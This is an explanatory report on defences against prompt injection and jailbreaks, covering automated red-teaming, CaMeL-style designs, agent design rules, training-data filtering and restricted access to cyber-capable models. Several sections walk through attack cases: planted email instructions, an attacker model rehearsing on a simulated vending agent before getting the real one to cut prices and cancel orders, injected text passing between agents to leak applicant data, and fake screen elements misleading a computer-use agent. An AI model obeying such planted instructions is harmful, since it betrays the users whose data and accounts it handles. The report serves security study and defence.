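OpenAI gave no success rates when it announced the loop, but it published some in July 2026. *GPT-Red* describes a stronger attacking model that trains at the same time as the models it attacks, so it has to find new attacks as they improve. The attacking model found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. An early version also found a new class of attack whose success rate against GPT-5.1 reached 95% or more. This class succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

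The most impressive figure is that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" injections. But GPT-Red also helped train the model, so this is weak evidence of how it would fare against other attackers. OpenAI reports separate results for "indirect" injections, including attacks through web browsing, which matter more for Atlas. For several of those tests, OpenAI says only that the model gets more than 97% right.

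A later model seems to show the same gap. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If each indirect attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries.

All these figures come from OpenAI. There is less outside evidence, and it is less favorable. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas, past their guardrails six months after OpenAI announced the loop. We can't infer from one success how often attacks on Atlas work, but it shows that the loop hadn't found and fixed every weakness.

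### When a fast response doesn't help

Everything so far assumes that the defender runs the model. A company that releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't limit attempts, watch for probing or ban anybody. It can publish a better version, but attackers can keep the old one. They can also see the model's reasoning and calculate its gradients, so OpenAI's main advantage over outsiders disappears.

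An attacker can also practice on one system and attack another. OpenAI tried this on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. *GPT-Red* describes how the attacking model refined its attacks on a simulated copy of the agent and then used them on the real one. It got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Nearly all the trial and error took place on the copy, where a detector guarding the real machine would not have picked it up.

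This was easier than most real attacks would be, because the simulation closely matched the real agent. Attacks transfer less well between different models, but the 12% success rate that Jain and colleagues found for replays may be enough for a patient attacker. If he has 20 such attacks and their results are independent, trying each one once gives him a 92% chance that at least one works.

Finally, some harm, such as the theft of an email, is done once an attack succeeds, however fast the company responds. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little damage or the attacker needs the jailbroken model for a long time. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a crime over several weeks gives the company many chances to notice and stop him. The company may also get an early warning if people first use a new jailbreak for something minor, such as making the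 model swear. An attacker who has practiced elsewhere and wants only one dangerous answer gives no such warning.

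## Can a system be built so that fooling the model gains the attacker nothing?

A planted instruction can steal someone's email only if the agent that reads the instruction can also send mail. A defender can therefore try to design the system so that a fooled model can't do much damage. Programmers have already done this for databases, where it nearly ended a long arms race.

### The fix for SQL injection

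Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a library's website looks up a borrower by pasting whatever he types between the quotation marks in this command:

SELECT * FROM loans WHERE name = ' '

This works for Smith but not for O'Brien, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and reads "Brien" as the next part of the command. An attacker can exploit this by typing an apostrophe followed by commands of his own. This attack, called SQL injection, can let him copy or change the whole database.

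In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the FBI recommend parameterized queries. They warn that removing suspicious characters from the input instead is brittle and that attackers can often get around it. With a parameterized query, the programmer first sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs. The database parses the command and only then receives the name. It searches for a borrower with whatever name arrives, even if that name is full of apostrophes and commands. The programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers will try next, because nothing they type can change the command.

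Adoption took much longer than invention. MySQL, a widely used database, added this feature in 2004. By 2007, some specialists considered SQL injection an "unforgivable" flaw, but in 2023 it was still on a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. That year, the criminal group Cl0p exploited flaws in a file-transfer program to steal data. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites a count of 2,769 affected organizations and almost 95 million people.

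David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is more optimistic about SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. He writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Both accounts can be right, since a single carelessly built product can expose thousands of customers.

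### Security keys

Similarly, one defense against phishing works even when the victim is fooled. Many services text their users a login code as a second check after the password, but a fake login page can ask for the code too, and the attacker then types it into the real site. A hardware security key is a small device that the user plugs in instead of entering a code. It creates a different cryptographic key for each website, so the user has no code to give away, and the device's response to a fake page is useless on the real one.

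Google began requiring all its employees to use security keys in early 2017. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2018), the company said that nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees' work accounts since then. It was counting reported or confirmed takeovers, so it could have missed some. Google (2019) also ran a year-long study of account hijacking with two universities. According to HotHardware's *Google Preaches Importance Of Basic Account Hygiene To Combat Hackers*, texted codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Prompts on the user's phone stopped 99% of bulk attacks and 90% of targeted ones, and security keys stopped all attacks of both kinds.

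A reader of KrebsOnSecurity objected that attackers would just switch to malware, which the keys don't stop. Some surely will, but putting malware on someone's computer is usually harder than sending them a link to a fake page.

### Why the SQL remedy doesn't carry over

Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection because the database handles commands and data differently. David C argues that a language model makes no such distinction, since it only predicts the next token, whoever wrote the earlier ones. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection.

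This argument is incomplete, because a computer's processor also handles only numbers. Designers solved the problem for processors by marking parts of memory as data, which the processor then won't run. Some defenses also mark text for language models, but a model only learns from examples to follow the marks, whereas a processor follows them every time. Attackers have repeatedly found inputs for which that training fails. The argument is therefore convincing for present models, but it doesn't rule out a future design that enforces the separation between instructions and data.

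David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he thinks they can't fix it in a language model. He therefore advises them to assume that an attacker may gain direct access to every tool the model can use, and to limit the damage with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule every time. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still refining his attack. If the remaining risk is too high, he adds, the task may not suit a language model.

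His pessimism is about what happens inside a model. A developer can still keep instructions and data apart by giving them to different models.

### One email task in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich did this in a system called CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it with an example in which the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

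1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, has another model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and fetches the email.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. It can't use any tools, and the interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.
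4. The interpreter stores the address with labels. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that they record where a piece of data came from and who may read it. The address came from the email, so it is untrusted.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Now suppose the email contains a planted instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't forward anything, and the privileged model, which could, never receives the instruction. The program has one step that sends mail, and it sends only the reminder.

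The attacker might still get the quarantined model to return his own address instead of Bob's. He would then learn about the meeting, or receive a confidential document if the user had asked to send one. An earlier design, described in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), had this weakness because it used the two models without the labels. CaMeL's labels are meant to catch this attack. For example, a policy could refuse to send a document to anyone who isn't already allowed to read it.

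### How well CaMeL works

Narisetty and colleagues summarize the results that CaMeL's inventors reported on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No attack covered by its threat model succeeded.

CaMeL also stopped almost all attacks in outside tests, but some of those tests found a far larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when it was not under attack. The paper presents a competing system, which completed 59 tasks, and its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL with five models and also found few successful attacks and a loss of usefulness.

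*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a new set of attacks, which succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defense and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL. CaMeL completed 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a defense that uses a language model to find and remove injections, let through 7.5% of the attacks but completed 90% of the tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, so the set may have held only 40 cases, with one attack succeeding against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor. Most people would choose PromptArmor on these figures, but it depends on a model recognizing the attack, and an attacker who studied it might do much better.

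Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. They built an alternative, with checks always on, that completed about as many of these tasks as CaMeL did without checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. So at least some of the lost usefulness seems to come from CaMeL's particular design.

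CaMeL also lacks a proof that its labels catch every leak. Garby and colleagues show how a leak can get past them. Suppose a program sets a flag to true and changes it to false only if the user's bank balance is small. If the balance is large, the program leaves the flag alone, so CaMeL doesn't label it as secret, but anyone who sees that it is still true learns that the balance is large. An outsider can't write the program, so he would need one that already worked this way.

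Another leak arises because CaMeL retries failed steps. An attacker who can observe whether the policy blocked each run learns one bit per run, so he would need about 14 runs to learn a four-digit PIN. CaMeL's inventors had themselves demonstrated two such indirect leaks. Garby and colleagues have a computer-checked proof for their own system, which covers any agent a developer writes in their language and requires deliberate exceptions to be marked in the program.

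### Agents that talk to other agents or use a screen

A system of several agents can be insecure even if each agent is secure. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read a database, another sent messages, and the third directed the other two. The user asked the system to send a summary of the job applicants to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat program. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the same information to an outside email address.

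The first two programs ran as planned. But the agent in charge pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its order to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole order as a trusted request, so its privileged model wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. This repeats the library's mistake of pasting data into an order, which lets the data change the order.

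Peters-Gill and colleagues used a remedy that is also familiar, giving the agents separate channels for orders and data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The remaining 0.2% matters because an attacker who knew about the flaw would aim for it. They had switched off CaMeL's data policies for these tests, so a suitable policy might have stopped the email from being stolen. The separate channels made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was smaller with more capable models.

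Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen pose a harder problem. The privileged model has to write the whole program without seeing the screen, so it must plan for pop-ups, failed clicks and unexpected page layouts. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues got this to work in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), with programs that averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

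An attacker can't add steps to such a program but can influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program had a reasonable step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. They also altered an advertisement's pixels so that the model reading the screen returned the wrong positions for buttons. A policy can't easily prevent this, because "click at this point" could mean almost anything. The defender must again make a model resist adversarial examples, although a successful attack can now do only what some branch of the program allows.

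### Simpler rules for building agents

Developers can apply the idea behind CaMeL in simpler ways. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so they describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs.

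| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Pick a wrong action from the list, if he is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Change the text of an email that the agent was going to send anyway |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get his own document wrongly counted as an invoice |
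| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads untrusted text without any tools | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change data that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's message once it has turned it into, say, a database search | Influence the search but not the wording of the reply |

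All six give up some flexibility. An action selector may be fine for a shop's customer service, where most people want to track an order or change a password, but it would make a poor research assistant.

David C recommends a shorter rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant that has read a stranger's email may do only what the stranger could do. Narisetty and colleagues find nearly the same idea in a 1977 security model by K. J. Biba, in which a program that reads less trustworthy data loses the right to change more trustworthy data.

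Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers more choice. Unless a human supervises it, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example is a bot that manages someone's inbox and has all three. A spam email could tell it to collect the user's private mail and send it to the attacker. The developer could stop this attack by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, by keeping it away from private data, or by requiring a human to check any draft to an untrusted recipient.

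The rule is easy to remember and would prevent many thefts, but limiting an agent to two of the properties doesn't make it safe. In a talk reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), security researcher Ariel Fogel called the rule a helpful way to limit damage but said research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present.

An agent built to follow the rule could still do harm. An agent that browses the web and fills out forms, with no access to private data, could post spam on hundreds of websites. An agent that reads untrusted text and private data but can't act on its own could give its user a false summary. A trusted friend could forward a stranger's message, bringing untrusted text into an inbox that was supposed to have none. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover spam or misinformation, so Fogel's criticism mostly applies to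 developers who treat the rule as a guarantee.

To compare these approaches, suppose a user wants her assistant to read each new email and add any meeting request to her calendar. If the assistant's privileges drop to the sender's, it can add the meeting only if strangers are allowed to write in her calendar. Under the Rule of Two, she has to approve each entry because the task involves all three properties. With CaMeL, the privileged model can write a program that adds an entry whenever the quarantined model reports a request. An attacker can then create a false meeting but can't make the assistant do anything else, and a cautious policy would still require the user's approval first. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem for such defenses is handling tasks like this, where untrusted text has to cause an action.

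### What people still have to get right

All these safeguards depend on someone having written sensible rules. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles with security policies himself and is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about them. Even an apparently strict rule can help an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Fogel found lists of approved commands made some attacks easier, because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

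The labels can be wrong too. Most of these systems trust whatever the user types, so if a user copies a paragraph from a malicious website into a request, the privileged model will treat it as the user's own words. Narisetty and colleagues point out that one system, FIDES, treats unlabeled data as trusted, so a programmer who forgets a label creates a vulnerability.

When the rules don't settle a question, the system usually asks the user, who may stop reading the questions. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 5,000 is hostile. The user will see one hostile request every 250 days on average, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Even experts can be fooled. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. A system that asks less often is more likely to get a careful answer, but it needs better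 rules.

None of these checks can verify that what the agent read is true. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient or add another email, but it can change what the boss reads. The message passes every check because it is the right kind of message and goes to the right person. Narisetty and colleagues, who note that CaMeL's inventors explicitly excluded such harms from its goals, expect this gap to grow as people act on more of what agents write.

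### Slow adoption

Few developers seem to have adopted the strictest designs. In a sponsored SC Media article in August 2026, a writer at the security firm Sophos said that no mainstream agent software had yet adopted CaMeL or the two-model design, citing coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Sophos sells security products, so it has a reason to stress what other products lack, but the loss of usefulness would easily explain why developers hesitate. The writer recalled that companies had abandoned trials of agents with too many restrictions because the agents accomplished so little.

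Less drastic safeguards are more common. SC Media notes that most agent software now includes a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections an agent can use, though users often have to switch it on. A sandbox doesn't help if the agent misuses something it needs for its job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also advises companies to keep agents' tasks within permitted bounds, since a valid login doesn't show which actions somebody has authorized.

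Progent, the external rule checker discussed earlier, is easier to adopt than CaMeL because developers can add it to an existing agent. But in the independent test by Narisetty and colleagues, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27% when the agent used Progent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

Parameterized queries were easier to adopt, because they do the same job as the unsafe method with little extra work. Even so, they took about two decades and many breaches to become normal. A defense that makes the product noticeably worse will probably spread more slowly, unless better models reduce the loss in quality or a serious breach changes buyers' minds. David C fears that a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection may come first.

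### Why this helps less with jailbreaks

Narisetty and colleagues distinguish chatbots that produce harmful output from agents that take harmful actions. An agent's harmful action has to pass through a tool, where ordinary software can stop it. But a jailbreaker usually wants the text itself. When the detective-novel chatbot names the murderer, the harm is done as soon as the reader sees the name. The publisher could check every answer first, but that would require judging what the answer means, which brings back the problems with proving anything about output filters.

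CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The privileged model receives the request directly and writes a program to carry it out, so separating the user's text from third-party text doesn't help against jailbreaks.

A redesign can still work against a hostile user if he wants the system to take an action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount. The system turns his message into a search for current offers, then deletes the message before writing a reply, so his arguments can't persuade the model. The dealer could go further and have an ordinary program set the price, so that the chatbot couldn't change it even if it agreed to a discount.

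For forbidden text, the nearest equivalent is to keep the information out of the system. The publisher could give the chatbot only the chapters the reader has finished. This fails if the model already learned the ending from reviews in its training data. Keeping information out is much harder with dangerous knowledge that overlaps with ordinary science. For example, to explain to a chemistry student why two cleaning products shouldn't be mixed, a model needs information about what happens when they are.

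## When is it better not to enter the contest?

The defenses described so far protect a system that somebody has already decided to run. A company can also decide not to run the system, or give up the part that attackers want.

Suppose a company expects a new AI assistant to bring in a benefit of 100 over a year. Defending the assistant costs 20, and a successful attack would cost 1,000. If p is the probability of such an attack, the company's expected gain is

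100 − 20 − 1,000p

This is positive only if p is below 8%. In general, deployment is worthwhile if p is less than (B − D)/L, where B is the benefit, D the cost of defense and L the loss.

A defense can work and still not justify deploying an assistant. Suppose the assistant is worth 100 to a company, a compromise would cost 1,000, and a defense costs 20. If the undefended assistant has a 15% chance of being compromised, the company expects to lose 50. A defense that cuts the chance to 10% reduces the expected loss to 20, but the company would lose nothing by not deploying the assistant. If the defense also halves the assistant's usefulness, as PIGuard nearly did to an agent in tests by Nasr and colleagues, the benefit drops to 50 and the break-even chance of compromise falls from 8% to 3%.

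The company rarely knows p. If it thinks 2% and 20% are equally likely, it should treat p as 11% and decline. It could learn more from a small trial, but attackers may ignore the system until it holds something worth stealing.

The answer also changes when other people bear part of the loss. If the company bears only 200 of the 1,000, its break-even chance of compromise rises from 8% to 40%. At a 30% chance, it expects to gain 20 while everyone else expects to lose 240. A company can also make the opposite mistake. If it bears the whole loss but collects only 30 of the benefit, because the rest goes to its users, it will decline unless the chance of compromise is below 1%.

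Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers should bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones. They add that no legal tool exists to enforce this.

### Attacks nobody needs to make

A defense is worth building only if attackers would otherwise use the attack it stops. Much of the research on adversarial examples assumed that an attacker must alter an image so slightly that nobody can see the difference. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real case in which an attacker would face this limit and didn't find a compelling one.

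The usual example of an attack was a stop sign with subtle changes that fool a self-driving car. An attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers have to make the car safe at a junction with no visible sign anyway. Once they have done that, a defense against subtle changes to the sign probably adds little.

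Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defenses make this easier because they increase the classifier's errors on such images. Even a defense that nobody had broken within its stated limits could fail outside them. One such defense, for the MNIST digits, assumed that an attacker could change each pixel only by a limited amount. When the researchers altered only the background and left the digit legible, the defended classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries.

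Whether a defense is worth the extra mistakes on ordinary images depends on how common attacks are. If it loses c points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains g points on attacked ones, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of attacked images is above c/(c + g). Gilmer and colleagues cite a defense for which this threshold was 7.1%. A defense that lost 3 points and gained 39 would have the same threshold. A spam filter might well face that many attacks, but a program that sorts holiday photos probably won't.

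Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. He thought the total number of mistakes mattered less than whether an attacker could easily find and repeat them. On this view, a defense that removes predictable mistakes might be worthwhile even if it adds some random ones.

The criticism applies less to jailbreaks and prompt injection, which people do attempt. It does apply to the certificates against added gibberish, since a jailbreaker can reword the request instead.

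### Attackers with a good reason

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argues that some "attackers" are people resisting a system that somebody is using on them. This is an objection to counting every successful attack as a loss, as this report has done so far. A face-recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Other attacks can reveal whether a developer trained a system on a particular person's photo, which might help that person bring a court case.

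Albert and colleagues imagine an arms race between protesters and a surveillance state. The protesters wear masks, and the state adopts software that recognizes partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing with patterns that confuse the software. The state counters that too, so the protesters try specially printed glasses. The state then gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. The protesters are now worse off than when they started, because a gait is harder to hide than a face. The scenario is hypothetical, although they cite published research for most of the steps.

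One proposal is for companies to refuse to strengthen AI systems against resistance where human rights are at risk, and to turn away governments with poor human rights records. Its proponents admit that voluntary measures of this kind have had limited success in stopping abuses of commercial spyware.

Refusing to supply a defense also helps the bank robber, so a company has to consider who is likely to use the system and on whom. Some people who resist a machine are harder to sympathize with. David C of the NCSC gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in his CV telling a recruiter's language model to approve him for interview. The applicant may be right that the screening is unfair, but if his trick works, he takes an interview from somebody else.

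### Leaving out the language model

David C warns organizations about claims that a product can "stop" prompt injection, because he expects some risk to remain whatever precautions they take. If that risk is unacceptable for a task, he thinks a language model may not be suitable for it.

The recruiter could use an application form instead, with boxes for qualifications and years of experience, and have an ordinary program check the answers. The program would be worse at judging an unusual career, but it couldn't follow instructions hidden in the text.

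When a safer alternative exists, the language model has to be better than that alternative, which is a stricter test than being better than nothing. Suppose the form provides a benefit of 70 with no risk of compromise. The language model then adds only 30, and the defense uses up 20 of that, so the break-even chance of compromise falls from 8% to 1%. Applicants can also lie on a form, and any losses from that would count in the language model's favor.

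### Leaving out the knowledge

A company that sells a chatbot needs a language model, but it can try to keep dangerous information out of the training data. If that works, the model can't provide the information even to a jailbreaker who gets past its refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with a benchmark of questions that are harmless in themselves.

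Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for words on a list. Over 90% of documents contain too few of these words to need a closer look, so they go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then judges the rest. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

For the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final phase, they compared using the word list alone, which removed 9.4% of documents, with adding the classifier, which reduced this to 5.0%.

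On the hardest version of the test, the filtered models did no better than random guessing, and their performance on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably suffer. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-choice benchmark, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

The filtering was also unusually hard to undo. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo Circuit Breakers, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when it deals with a forbidden subject.

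Ten thousand steps is still not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that running it longer would cost little more. They think good training data would be harder to get, since the benchmark and its documents cost over $200,000 to make. That expense would discourage a hobbyist much more than a government.

An attacker can also give a filtered model the missing knowledge. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. This may help an attacker less than it seems, because someone who has the right paper can read it without the model. Adding Circuit Breakers stopped the models from using the passage, but none of the defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

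These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so it's unclear whether a much more capable model could work out the missing facts from the biology it still knows. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. It's also hard to see how filtering would work for hacking, because a model that can repair security holes has to understand them.

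### Choosing who may use it

A developer can instead keep such a skill in the model and restrict who may use it. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but at first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. Members of Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's access program for security work, would get access next.

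Releasing a system only to vetted users can make sense even when a general release doesn't. Suppose a general release would bring in 100, cost 20 to defend and have a 12% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, for an expected loss of 40. If vetted users provide 60 of the benefit, and limiting access to them cuts the chance of the loss to 2% while defense still costs 20, the restricted release has an expected gain of 20.

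Some evidence suggests that vetted users provide a benefit. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how the Polish agency CERT Polska used the company's models to help find six flaws in widely used router software, which the manufacturer then fixed. A European review of 27 software projects used models from OpenAI and others, and the programmers responsible for the projects confirmed 95% of the 88 suspected flaws they assessed. OpenAI is describing its own product here, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

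It's harder to judge how well OpenAI chooses the users. Fortune reports that the first testers included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organizations. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reports that the program gained a second, higher tier only in August.

Max Justicz, a startup founder who looks for security flaws as a hobby, told Fernholz (*OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*) that he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's license. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then took two hours to find a flaw that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a common operating system. He reported it, and the maintainers fixed it. He complained that OpenAI had since made the service worse at finding flaws. So the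 identity check may be too easy for a criminal to pass, while the limits frustrate honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive work.

Vetting moves part of the contest to identity checks. An attacker who can't find a jailbreak may be able to borrow a license, forge one or steal a vetted user's account. Identity fraud is also an arms race, but it may be a better one for the defender. Security keys protect accounts well, the police can look for a person who has shown identification, and a program with thousands of members is easier to watch than the whole public. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI added identity and account-security requirements when it released a stronger cybersecurity model to its higher tier in November.

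O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining vetting users with filtering training data. A company could train its model without the dangerous knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only for vetted users. Anyone else who jailbroke the model would be unable to extract the knowledge from it.

### Defending somewhere else

Sometimes a request doesn't contain enough information to determine whether answering it would help an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of a phishing email that tells someone about an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment. The text could be ordinary, because the harm is in the attachment, which the model isn't given. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email would be to have it refuse to write emails.

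They therefore recommend placing most defenses against misuse outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Detecting misuse afterwards is also easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an investigator can examine hundreds of requests from the same account and see what happened next.

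Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also say their argument is weaker for prompt injection. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, accepts many of its points but objects to blanket rules about where safety measures belong. Finding security flaws seems to be a case where a blanket rule fails. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that openly available models added little risk in this area. Since then, it has become possible for a model to produce a working exploit, which does much more of the attacker's job than a polite email does.

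Outside defenses can still help here, because once somebody fixes a flaw, no attacker can exploit it, whichever model he uses. OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay limited to a few groups, so defenders need wider access to the same tools. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the company committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for those who protect essential services. Fernholz reports that OpenAI also used its new cybersecurity model to find 948 potential flaws in Linux and prepare patches for them. According to The Vanguard USA, the search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per potential flaw.

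The same approach can work outside computing. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that better ventilation in buildings would be worthwhile for existing viruses alone, and would also protect people against an engineered one. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such defenses impose a great cost on the rest of society, so a developer that relies on them may be passing its own costs on to others.

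### What if others don't hold back?

A company that declines to deploy an AI system loses its benefits and may lose customers to a competitor. How much harm this prevents depends on who would be harmed. A bank that keeps language models out of its payment system avoids losses from payments hijacked through them, whatever other banks do. But a developer that withholds a dangerous skill protects the public only until somebody else offers it. If there is a 75% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway, holding back prevents only a quarter of the expected harm. This argument suits a company that wants to release its model, and every rival can use it too.

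Open-weight models make the problem worse, because nobody can vet their users or recall the copies. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that these models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. For general ability, it had put the average gap since January at four months. The true gaps may be larger, since a comparison of public and private tests in *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

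On some tasks, the gap between open and restricted models is already small. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports tests by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks. An open model from DeepSeek completed 73% of the hacking tasks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's best restricted model. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 in tokens. The models were following multi-step instructions, so the tests don't show that DeepSeek could plan such attacks alone.

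The value of the "adaptation buffer" described earlier depends on how many flaws defenders fix before it ends. Suppose the buffer lasts six months, a restricted model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and vetted defenders fix 15% of the remaining ones each month. About 377 flaws are then left for attackers with an open model. If the vetting is so strict that defenders fix only 5% a month, about 735 are left.
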